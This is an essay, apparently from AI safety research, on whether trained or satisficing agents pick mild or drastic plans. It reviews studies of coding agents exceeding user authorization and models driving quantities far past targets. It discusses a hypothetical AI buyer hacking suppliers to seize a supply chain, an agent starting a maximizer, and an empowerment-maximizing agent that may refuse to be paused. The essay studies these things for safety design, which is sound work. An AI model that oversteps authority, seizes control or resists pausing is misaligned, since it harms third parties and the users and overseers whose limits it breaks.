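|---|---|
| 10% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 0.2% | 98.4% |

While a model finds no correct answers to a hard problem, updates from easier problems still change its network. These updates can make a rare solution to the hard problem even rarer before the model ever samples it. Zhou tested a remedy that keeps a Qwen2.5 model close to its base model on problems where all eight sampled answers are wrong. Compared with ordinary training, this improved both first-attempt success and success within 256 attempts.

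*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the loss of diversity to training on problems the model can already solve. Correct solutions that are already common receive more reinforcement and become more common still, as the single supplier did. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. After the fifth pass, training mostly discarded alternatives. By the last pass, the model's average first-attempt success on two harder benchmarks had risen only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while its success within 256 attempts had fallen from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

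When a trained generator loses the alternatives to its most common proposal, this does little harm to a satisficer's search as long as that proposal is acceptable. If it isn't, a generator that keeps repeating it can make the search take longer than an untrained generator would.

### Does training add anything new?

Chen and colleagues dispute the conclusion that training adds no new solutions. They tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They then trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, using a method that makes wrong answers less likely even when no right one appears. On the harder benchmarks, the resulting model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

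In the chair example, a rare plan can become more likely without ever having succeeded. If training lowers the score of the local shops, every other plan's probability rises in the same proportion. The rare plan must have some probability to begin with, but 256 failures do not show that it had none. A solution with a probability of one in a thousand would not appear in 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time.

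A base model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking, training can hardly add a proposal. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random strings of words would eventually include a correct solution. The disagreement is therefore over how many attempts a model should be allowed and still count as able to solve a problem.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models that had gone through this training with the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote out long chains of reasoning, a case that the 2025 study had left open. Yang divided the gain in first-attempt success into finishing before a length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics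 and maths problems, and even that may include problems the starting model could have solved with more attempts. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5 per cent held up when Yang sampled them again or read the answers.

Most of the change came from the trained model finishing more answers when the limit was tight, and from it being right more often when the starting model had enough room to finish. In his own small training run, Yang found that the model used words such as "wait" and "actually" half as often after training, with no change in accuracy on problems it had finished both times. These words often mark a point where the model drops one idea and tries another. The decline fits a generator that needs fewer tests within a single answer, although the model may also have learned to express less hesitation in its writing.

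*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller check. The base model solved, within 64 attempts, all 29 grade-school problems that the model had got right only after training. However, a much longer training run produced a modest gain in reasoning, so the result for short runs may not hold for long ones.

Making old steps more reliable can have nearly the same effect as adding new solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves long solutions in this way. These solutions, like the 20-step takeover of the supply chain, work only if every step works. If each of 20 steps works half the time, the whole solution works about once in a million attempts, but if each works 90 per cent of the time, it works 12 per cent of the time. The model could already perform every step, but the finished solution is new for practical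 purposes. Drastic plans with many steps could become workable in the same way.

These accounts mostly agree that reinforcement learning helps only if a model already reaches some successful solutions. The synthetic experiments in *Primitives and Paths* (2026) found this pattern. Knowing the individual steps was not enough, but after a model was taught to combine them, it began to reach successful solutions, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

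### How often does an option have to succeed?

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this condition in a world they built, where they knew the right answer and every habit the model had learned. They trained small language models on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80 per cent of the time, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. With these settings, the best strategy is to try the key twice, then switch to the hammer.

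The base models copied the hedging of the players in their training games. After two failures with the key, the models gave the hammer a probability of 56 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised that to 77 per cent. It also reduced the probability of switching after one failure, which was too early, from 22 to 10 per cent. Reinforcement learning thus favoured the option more likely to pass in each situation, even though the key had earned most of the rewards overall.

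The result was different when the training games seldom showed anyone switching. When the hammer appeared in at most one in 232 of these decisions, no system learned to use it in any of 90 training runs. Training instead reduced the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would learn to switch by counting the groups of attempts in which the hammer would be expected to win at least once. With about 10 such groups over a whole run, one run in ten learned to switch. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did. When the researchers gave the failing setup four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

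We can roughly apply the same count to a drastic plan. Suppose a generator proposes the plan once in a million attempts and the plan always works. With groups of eight, it would take about 4.4 million groups, or 35 million attempts, for the plan to appear in 35 groups on average. The figure of 35 comes from tiny models and changes with model size and training settings, but it suggests that training tends to eliminate drastic plans that the base model hardly ever proposes, even if they would work well.

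Less reassuringly, most runs in the same experiment learned to switch for either all nine tested tools or none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general strategy from the other obstacles. If getting extra permissions or money often helps on some training tasks, a model could likewise learn to propose this on tasks where it had never tried it. Nobody has shown this for power-gaining plans in this setting, which contained only keys, hammers and similar tools.

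### Are first proposals stronger than the task needs?

None of these results shows whether training makes accepted options more extreme, because a correct answer to a maths problem cannot be too correct. Testing this requires tasks in which an agent can do too much.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks with bounded targets. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task. In one task, the model had to keep two levels near 100 while random events pushed them up and down. At each step it could add to either level, and it saw its rewards and all its past actions. The rules penalized any level more than 10 away from its target.

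Both models usually managed a single level well, but with two levels they sometimes pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near 100 for the first few steps. From step 31 it mostly added 15, 20, 25 and so on to the second level. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the level was 10,984 above its target. Under the stated rules, that step earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 in penalties. In another task, a model had to divide ten units at each step between two goals with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with balanced choices but gave all ten units to the first goal from step 11 to the end.

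The models lost reward by doing this, so it is hard to call it reward maximization. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models default to maximizing one quantity and that they tend to continue patterns in their past actions. Amounts that rise by five each time look very much like a number sequence the model is continuing. Its earlier actions would then determine what it proposes next, with no effective test to stop it.

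The study tested only two models, both small and from 2024. The researchers selected runs that illustrate failures and reported no overall failure rates. The rules gave the models points for consuming more, so some excess is to be expected. The study did not compare the models with base models, so we cannot tell from it whether reinforcement learning caused the drift.

### Measuring actions beyond what the user allowed

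Later studies test whether agents go beyond what a user has authorized, for example by reading private files or changing things outside the task. Qu (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested four coding products on 500 harmless tasks, in about 7,500 runs. On a set of paired tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs when Qu removed only that statement. Removing the statement raised the rate by between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points on every model that Qu could compare across products.

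A written limit could work by tightening the agent's test or by changing what the generator proposes, and the rates alone are not enough to tell which. But they show that an agent can look well behaved on a benchmark because the benchmark states exactly where the limit is.

Other test designs raise the rate of overstepping. *ScopeBench* (2026) used 30 security tasks in which the agent could reach its goal only by leaving the permitted area, so the order of its proposals could not help. The study therefore treats its rates as an upper bound for tasks that also have a permitted route. Even so, models with almost the same ability differed significantly in how well they kept to the limits, which suggests that overstepping does not depend on ability alone.

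*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the choice a satisficer faces. Each of its 648 tasks can be completed by a permitted route but also offers a tempting, unauthorized shortcut. In 86 per cent of the tasks, at least one recorded run succeeded without overstepping, so an agent could usually have done the job within its authority. But Cao, Zeng and colleagues designed the shortcuts to attract agents and checked them against real runs, so agents would overstep more often in these tasks than in ordinary work.

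*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three agent frameworks. On one subset, about three-quarters of runs completed the task without exceeding the agent's authority. The remaining quarter includes runs that failed to finish as well as runs that overreached, and each run had only five minutes, so it is not a rate of overreach.

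*OverAct* (2026) addresses the question more directly. It defines the smallest set of actions that a task needs, sets no outside limit, and looks for tool calls that reach further into private data than those actions do. This is a good measure of excess, but it does not separate the generator from the test, because the agent may have considered a smaller action first and rejected it.

### The missing experiment

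None of these studies holds the threshold fixed while changing only the generator and measuring how extreme the accepted option is. Researchers could do this with existing methods. They would need several hundred tasks in a simulated company, each with at least one mild plan and one drastic plan that pass the test about equally often. The prompt would state the goal without mentioning limits or shortcuts.

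A separate program would estimate each plan's chance of success and accept any plan at or above 0.90. It would ignore cost and side effects and stay the same throughout. The generators would be one base model and copies of it saved at several points in training, like those in the 2025 study. One set of copies would be trained with a reward for each accepted plan, another with larger rewards for plans with a higher chance of success, and a third to copy accepted plans.

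Each generator would propose plans until one passed. The researchers would run the accepted plan in the simulation and record how much money it spent, what permissions it acquired and what it changed permanently. They would compare these results with those of the mildest plan known to pass. They would also keep the rejected proposals, to see whether a generator had proposed a mild plan that failed. Repeating the experiment at thresholds of 0.80 and 0.97 would show how much the threshold affects the results.

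The separate test is essential because an ordinary agent uses the same network to propose and judge plans, so training could change both at once. To see whether training had also changed the judging, the researchers could give every saved copy the same list of plans and ask which ones it would accept.

The experiment would need about 435 independent runs for each generator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in drastic choices from 5 to 10 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Ten runs would be far too few, since a generator that chose drastic plans a quarter of the time could still choose none.

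The three-plan example implies that when the reward is simply for passing, training should amplify whichever kind of acceptable plan the base model already proposed more often. Accepted plans would then become more extreme only on tasks where drastic plans were more common to begin with. If they became more extreme on tasks where mild plans started out more common and passed just as often, there would have to be another cause, perhaps a strategy the model had learned on other tasks.

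## Can proposals be ordered so that the first acceptable one is mild?

Designers who can't count on training to put mild plans first could try to set the order themselves. The commenter who spelled out the proposal sequence under *Defining a limited satisficer* called a satisficer "well-behaved" if it considers options in ascending order of n, a measure of their effort and harmful side effects. If such an agent had to keep a room at the right brightness, it would consider adjusting the curtains very early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never reach that option.

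### What a strict order guarantees

When a well-behaved satisficer accepts an option x, it has already rejected every option with a lower n. No acceptable option is therefore milder than x, and the agent has solved the problem

minimize n(x) subject to u(x) ≥ t.

This is the best-first claim applied only to the acceptable options, with −n in place of u. As the commenter noted, the agent is in effect solving two optimization problems, one on u and one on n.

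The table lists two invented versions of n for the chair plans. One counts effort and side effects, and the other counts only the money the buyer spends.

| Plan | Chance of success | n: effort and side effects | n: money only |
|---|---|---|---|
| local shops | 0.80 | 1 | $6,000 |
| one supplier | 0.92 | 2 | $5,000 |
| three suppliers | 0.96 | 5 | $5,600 |
| buy the supplier | 0.98 | 400 | $3,000,000 |
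| control the supply chain | 0.999 | 20,000 | $900 |

If n counts effort and side effects, the buyer rejects the local shops and orders from one supplier. But the guarantee covers only plans that the generator proposes. The buyer orders from three suppliers if the generator never proposes ordering from one, and ends up owning a furniture company if it proposes neither.

Strict ordering also takes a lot of computation. To sort a list, the agent has to work out n for every option before it tests any of them. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are about ten trillion ten-step plans. The agent could avoid listing them all by building plans the way uniform-cost search builds routes, always extending the unfinished plan with the lowest n. But that works only if no later step can lower a plan's n, for instance by repairing damage from an earlier step. The agent also still has to test every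 plan milder than the one it takes.

The commenter wanted to keep the savings in computation that make satisficing useful, so they suggested a looser version in which n only "generally" increases. This gives up the guarantee, since one drastic plan near the front of the list can break it. How much protection remains depends on the size of the errors. Suppose the generator sorts plans by estimates of n that are within a factor of k of the true values. The estimate for the mildest acceptable plan is then at most k times its true n. The accepted plan has an estimate no higher than that, and its true n is at most k times its estimate. So the accepted plan's n is at most k² times the minimum.

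With k = 3, the chair buyer might order from three suppliers instead of one, but it couldn't buy the supplier, because 400 is more than nine times 2. The estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 14 before buying the supplier could come first, and by a factor of 100 before taking control of the supply chain could. A rough order is good enough if drastic plans are vastly worse than mild ones and the errors have a known limit, which they don't if the order merely tends to increase.

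### When the measure of effort is wrong

The money-only column reverses the result. Suppose the buyer is an AI system that can break into the suppliers' ordering systems and redirect everybody else's chairs for $900 of computing time. Control of the supply chain is then the cheapest plan, so the buyer tests it first and accepts it. The buyer still minimizes n perfectly, but n leaves out the harm. The designers have replaced the pressure towards a very high u with pressure towards a very low n.

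This pressure grows with the number of options. Suppose one acceptable plan in 1,000 is harmful but wrongly scored by n as the mildest. An agent that picked an acceptable plan at random would pick a harmful one 0.1 per cent of the time, however many plans it had. An agent that considers plans strictly in order of n picks a harmful one whenever the generator has found one, which becomes more likely as the number of plans grows.

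| Acceptable plans found | Chance that a strict order picks a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

Training could make this worse, because a generator rewarded for accepted proposals would learn which plans n underrates.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, recommend against minimizing any safety measure outright. They suggest drawing actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−βn), where n is the score and a higher β favours low scores more strongly. Suppose the harmful plans score 0, ordinary acceptable plans score 1, and β is 2. Each harmful plan is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one. Since only one plan in 1,000 is harmful, the agent takes a harmful plan less than 1 per cent of the time, however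 many plans the generator adds. But the agent will also sometimes take a worse plan when n ranks the plans correctly. Raising β makes the draw closer to the strict order, with the same risks.

Stuart Armstrong's point that designers have to put in any restraint deliberately also applies to sorting by n, because the sorted list contains only the restraint that somebody wrote into n. A commenter in his thread pointed out that many people assume interfering with the world takes effort. Where that is false, an agent that avoids effort may do enormous damage. Armstrong agreed, and said this was why he wanted to penalize additions like "and kill all humans" directly.

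He also proposed a test that would reveal the flaw in measuring only money. Designers would give the AI imaginary destructive powers that cost nothing to use, then see whether it used them. A buyer that leaves the supply chain alone only because taking it over costs too much would fail. *Defining a limited satisficer* also describes how a properly limited agent should affect others. Such an agent would not effectively help an agent that maximizes the same utility function, or effectively resist one that minimizes it, and other agents would gain little by reprogramming it. These criteria are more demanding than counting dollars, but someone would still have to turn them into numbers that a generator could sort by.

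### Orders that don't measure harm

Designers who can't measure side effects could order plans by something easier to observe and hope that it goes with mildness. One candidate is how easy a plan is to compute. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that runs all possible programs in rounds. In round k, it gives every program of length l, up to k bits, a total of 2^(k − l) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's running time. A program of l bits that needs t steps first finishes in the round where k reaches

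l + log2(t).

An agent could use Levin search as a proposal generator by treating each program's output as a plan and testing it. Suppose a 30-bit program needs about a million (2^20) steps to print an order to one supplier. It finishes in round 50. If no program is the beginning of another, the rounds through round 50 take at most 2^51 steps in total, which is 26 days at a billion steps a second. A 45-bit program that spends 2^30 steps working out a takeover of the supply chain would not finish until round 75, after the search has stopped, so the buyer never sees its plan.

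But this order depends on the effort of producing a plan, not on what happens when the agent carries it out. "Break into every supplier's computer" is a short plan too. The order also depends on the programming language. If the language has a brief command that runs a powerful planning program, then any plan that program can produce has a short description. Levin search doesn't require anyone to list possible harms in advance, but it favours mild plans only if they happen to be easier to compute.

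Imitating people requires a record of what people propose, and works badly on tasks that people can't do. Dima and colleagues offer a way to use such a record without copying it outright. They take the Kullback-Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare generators, between the agent's actions and those of a human-based default policy, and add it up over the plan. The total is large for plans that nobody would normally consider, including ones the designers didn't foresee. But because it measures how unusual a plan is, it misses harm that people do routinely and penalizes harmless new ideas.

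Designers can also use people's standards without copying their restraint. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) assumes that people often act to meet personal, possibly changing aspiration levels rather than act almost optimally. It trains an agent to surpass the aspiration levels of the people demonstrating a task. That may produce a better pilot for a simulated lunar lander, but an agent that beats people's standards has less reason to stay close to the plans people use.

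An agent can also start from doing nothing and improve its plan in small steps. If no step can raise u by more than d, the plan it accepts is worth less than t + d, because the last plan it rejected was worth less than t. For instance, a chair buyer might add one order at a time, with each order halving the chance of failure. Its chance of success rises from 0 to 0.50, 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.9375, so it stops after four orders, slightly above the threshold of 0.90.

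This limits u but not necessarily harm, since a buyer could reach 0.91 by stealing the chairs. Values can also jump, because a small change to a plan's wording, such as adding "and buy the company if it is late", can have a large effect. The search can also get stuck if every small change to an order from the local shops makes it worse, and allowing bigger changes then also allows bigger jumps. This approach works best when the designers can limit how much each step changes the world, but to set that limit they need something like n again.

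The designers could instead write a fixed list of plans and shuffle it. Each acceptable plan then has an equal chance of coming first, so the chair buyer takes control of the supply chain one time in four. Shuffling is worse than using ordinary human proposals, but better than letting a broker who earns more from drastic plans choose the order.

The broker must not be able to add to the list, though. If he writes 96 slightly different plans for controlling the supply chain and four mild ones, and all of them pass, shuffling puts a drastic plan first 96 per cent of the time. Removing the drastic plans would protect the furniture trade much better, but the agent would have nothing to offer when none of the remaining plans is good enough.

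### Aiming for a range

All these designs keep the satisficer's test. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads a project, SatisfIA, that also changes the test. Its agents try to bring a quantity into a target range, called an aspiration, so a result can be too high as well as too low.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes the simplest case, in which the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity exactly equal to a number E. Before acting, the agent uses a model of the world to work out the lowest and highest expected totals, L(a) and H(a), that it could still reach after each action a. It then goes through four steps.

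1. For each action, it sets a target e(a). This is E if E lies between L(a) and H(a), and otherwise whichever end of that range is nearer.
2. It picks one action, a−, whose target is at most E, and another, a+, whose target is at least E.
3. It takes a+ with probability p = (E − e(a−))/(e(a+) − e(a−)), and otherwise takes a−. If the two targets are equal, it can choose either.
4. After seeing the result, it updates E. If the lowest and highest totals it can now expect to add are L′ and H′, the new aspiration is

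E′ = L′ + λ(H′ − L′), where λ = (e(a) − L(a))/(H(a) − L(a)).

The new aspiration therefore has the same relative position in the new range as the old target had in the range for that action.

In the post's example, a household robot aims to get 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home and get none, or walk to a market and buy one or two packs of three. Staying at home has a target of 0. Walking leads to between 3 and 6 apples, so its target is 3. The robot walks with probability 2.5/3, or 5/6, and otherwise stays at home. If it walks, its new aspiration is 3 and it buys one pack. It therefore gets 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples on average.

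The robot could also take a bus, which reaches the market in time only two times out of three. The range for this action is 2 to 4, which includes the target of 2.5, so the robot can take the bus without randomizing. The target is a quarter of the way up the range, so if the bus arrives in time, the new aspiration is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. The robot then buys one pack three-quarters of the time and two packs otherwise. It averages 3.75 apples when it reaches the market in time and 2.5 overall.

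The post proves that this always works if the model of the world is correct, the task has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one, and the original aspiration is achievable. A satisficer with a target of at least 2.5 apples could walk to the market and buy six every time, but the aspiration-based robot can't, because its average would be too high.

### How much does an upper limit help?

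The limit applies to the average, and an agent can reach a moderate average by mixing extremes. The same post gives the example of an AI that must restore the pre-industrial climate and measures success by global mean temperature. It could get the right expected temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm's intermediate targets are meant to avoid such extremes, but the guarantee allows them.

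The chair buyer could do something similar. Suppose it aims for an expected success rate of 0.92 and picks two actions, buying from the local shops and taking control of the supply chain. It then has to take control with probability (0.92 − 0.80)/(0.999 − 0.80), or about 60 per cent. If it had picked the single supplier, it would have reached exactly 0.92 with one order. The algorithm accepts either choice, so an upper limit on u doesn't reliably exclude even the plan with the highest u.

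What the agent does still depends on which actions it considers. A commenter on *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* recommended drawing actions from a mostly safe distribution instead of choosing those closest to the target, because the closest ones might involve an inner process that optimizes for exactly that target. A reply endorsed this summary. An example of such an inner process would be a buyer that seized the supply chain and then deliberately delivered the chairs 92 per cent of the time.

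Dima and colleagues extend the algorithm to several quantities at once. A shopper might aim for ten apples and oranges in total, at no more than one euro each. The agent picks one candidate action freely from all its available actions, plus others that shift the expected totals in different directions. It gives the freely chosen candidate as much probability as the aspiration allows and uses the others to compensate. The guarantee on the totals holds even if the method for picking candidates is "arbitrary", so mildness has to come from how the candidates are chosen, as in first-found satisficing.

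For this purpose, Dima and colleagues suggest several measures besides unusualness. One is the disordering potential, the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause from its new position if it tried. Ignoring chance events, an agent with one remaining choice among four actions scores 2 bits, and an agent with ten such choices in a row, each leading to a different future, scores 20 bits. A plan that gives the agent lasting control over many firms would score high even if the agent did not intend to use that control. The measure is therefore better than a count of money or effort at spotting plans that gain power. But it needs a model of what the agent could do later, and it is of little use for detecting harm that is perfectly predictable.

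### Is this still satisficing?

SatisfIA calls its approach "fundamentally different" from satisficing, because a satisficer still has an objective where more is better and merely stops early. The difference matters for apples, temperature or body weight, where too much can be as bad as too little. It matters much less for the chair buyer, who loses nothing if the chairs are more likely to arrive. A natural aspiration for the buyer is a success rate anywhere from 0.90 to 1, which is the same as a satisficer's threshold of 0.90.

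Dima and colleagues treat satisficing as the special case in which the top of the range is the highest achievable value. They add that such an agent may not remain a plain satisficer, because its range doesn't always widen when new possibilities open up. Suppose the apple robot wants at least 2 apples on average and takes the bus, which leads to an average of between 2 and 4. If the bus arrives in time, the robot could get between 3 and 6. Under their rule, the new aspiration keeps its width of 2 and runs from 3.5 to 5.5, so the robot can't decide to buy six apples for certain. This restrains it only slightly, since it can still buy six apples five times out of six.

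Ranges can also limit harm directly if the designers can name it. Dima and colleagues let a user set a minimum probability for each desirable event and a maximum for each undesirable one. For the chairs, the user might ask for at least a 0.90 chance of delivery and at most a 0.01 chance of taking over any other firm. This would stop the mixture of local shops and control described above, but not harm that the user forgot to mention.

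The evidence for these designs is mostly mathematical. An early version that used learning, *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, showed promise when an agent chose repeatedly among a few options with uncertain rewards, but it fell short in more complex settings. Dima and colleagues ran simulations on random decision trees to see how quickly their algorithm could find the policies it needs. These simulations help estimate how much computation the method needs, but they don't show whether a capable agent would choose mild plans.

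Heitzig's later work with Ram Potham moves away from target ranges. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an agent that aims to increase people's ability to reach many possible goals. The agent maximizes this ability only "softly", with some randomness, to avoid the risks of over-optimization. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the measure of power from a list of desired properties. A person who can be sure of reaching any one of k goals has log2(k) bits of power. The total gives more weight to people with little power, so the agent can't easily make up for one person's loss with another's gain.

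This measure could be a better n than money. If a supply-chain takeover leaves a timber merchant with one possible customer instead of eight, and each customer counts as one goal, the merchant loses 3 bits even if the takeover costs only $900. But the agent has to predict how people will behave under many possible goals, and errors in those predictions would create the same kind of loophole as any other error in n. Heitzig and Potham also expect some unwanted incentives, including that the agent may sometimes refuse to be paused.

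Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that satisficers and quantilizers are worthwhile, arguing that they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution and so would significantly reduce performance. This seems right for a low threshold on a demanding task. It is less convincing against putting mild plans first, because an agent that does so can keep a high threshold and still reach stronger plans when the mild ones fail. It mainly loses time testing milder plans that don't work.

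### What a stronger generator does to each design

A stronger generator can find more plans, devise more elaborate ones, or do the same work faster. Each of these changes affects the designs differently, and so does the possibility that the agent meets its threshold by building a maximizer, which was Armstrong's original worry about satisficers.

| Design | Effect of a stronger generator | When "build a maximizer" could come early |
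|---|---|---|
| Ascending order of n | finds more harmful plans that n underrates | if n counts the work of building it but not what it does afterwards |
| Levin search | more speed keeps the order but reaches later plans; a richer language can move drastic plans forward | if a general optimizer is a short program, or the language already includes one |
| Imitating people | a better copy stays about as mild as the people it copies, unless developers also train it for success | if people themselves often hand such tasks to AI agents |
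| Small improvements | may find small changes that have huge effects | if running a new program counts as one small step |
| Shuffled fixed list | none, if the generator can't change the list | only if it is on the list |
| Target range | can hit the range by more elaborate means | if the agent considers it and the maximizer would aim for the range |

Imitating people looks like the safest way to avoid a maximizer only as long as people don't build maximizers themselves. Programmers now regularly give tasks to AI agents, so a generator that copies their current habits could propose "start an agent and tell it to get the chairs" before it proposes phoning a supplier. Whether that plan is dangerous depends on the agent. A generator that copied how people bought chairs in 1990 would propose the plan much later, but it would also leave out harmless plans that are now routine.

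The remedy for the well-behaved satisficer is to include everything a plan's products go on to do in the plan's n. If starting a maximizer counts as a few minutes' work, with an n of 0.5, it comes before every plan in the chair table. If the maximizer would then seize the supply chain, the plan's n should be at least 20,000. But the buyer may not be able to predict what a more capable system will do. It could sort plans by the highest n it can't rule out, but this would move many new but harmless plans to the back of the list along with plans that start unpredictable successors.

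The designs can also compensate for one another's weaknesses. Suppose a generator that imitates people supplies 50 acceptable plans, and the agent takes the one with the lowest n. If one plan in 1,000 is a harmful one that n underrates, a list of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing such a plan, compared with 63 per cent for a list of 1,000. The short list limits how far the agent can exploit errors in n, and choosing by n removes most of the openly drastic plans that people occasionally propose. This combination works only if ordinary proposals succeed often enough to produce 50 acceptable plans. On harder tasks, the designers would have to let the generator search more widely, and each plan it added would increase the chance that the list contains one n gets wrong.
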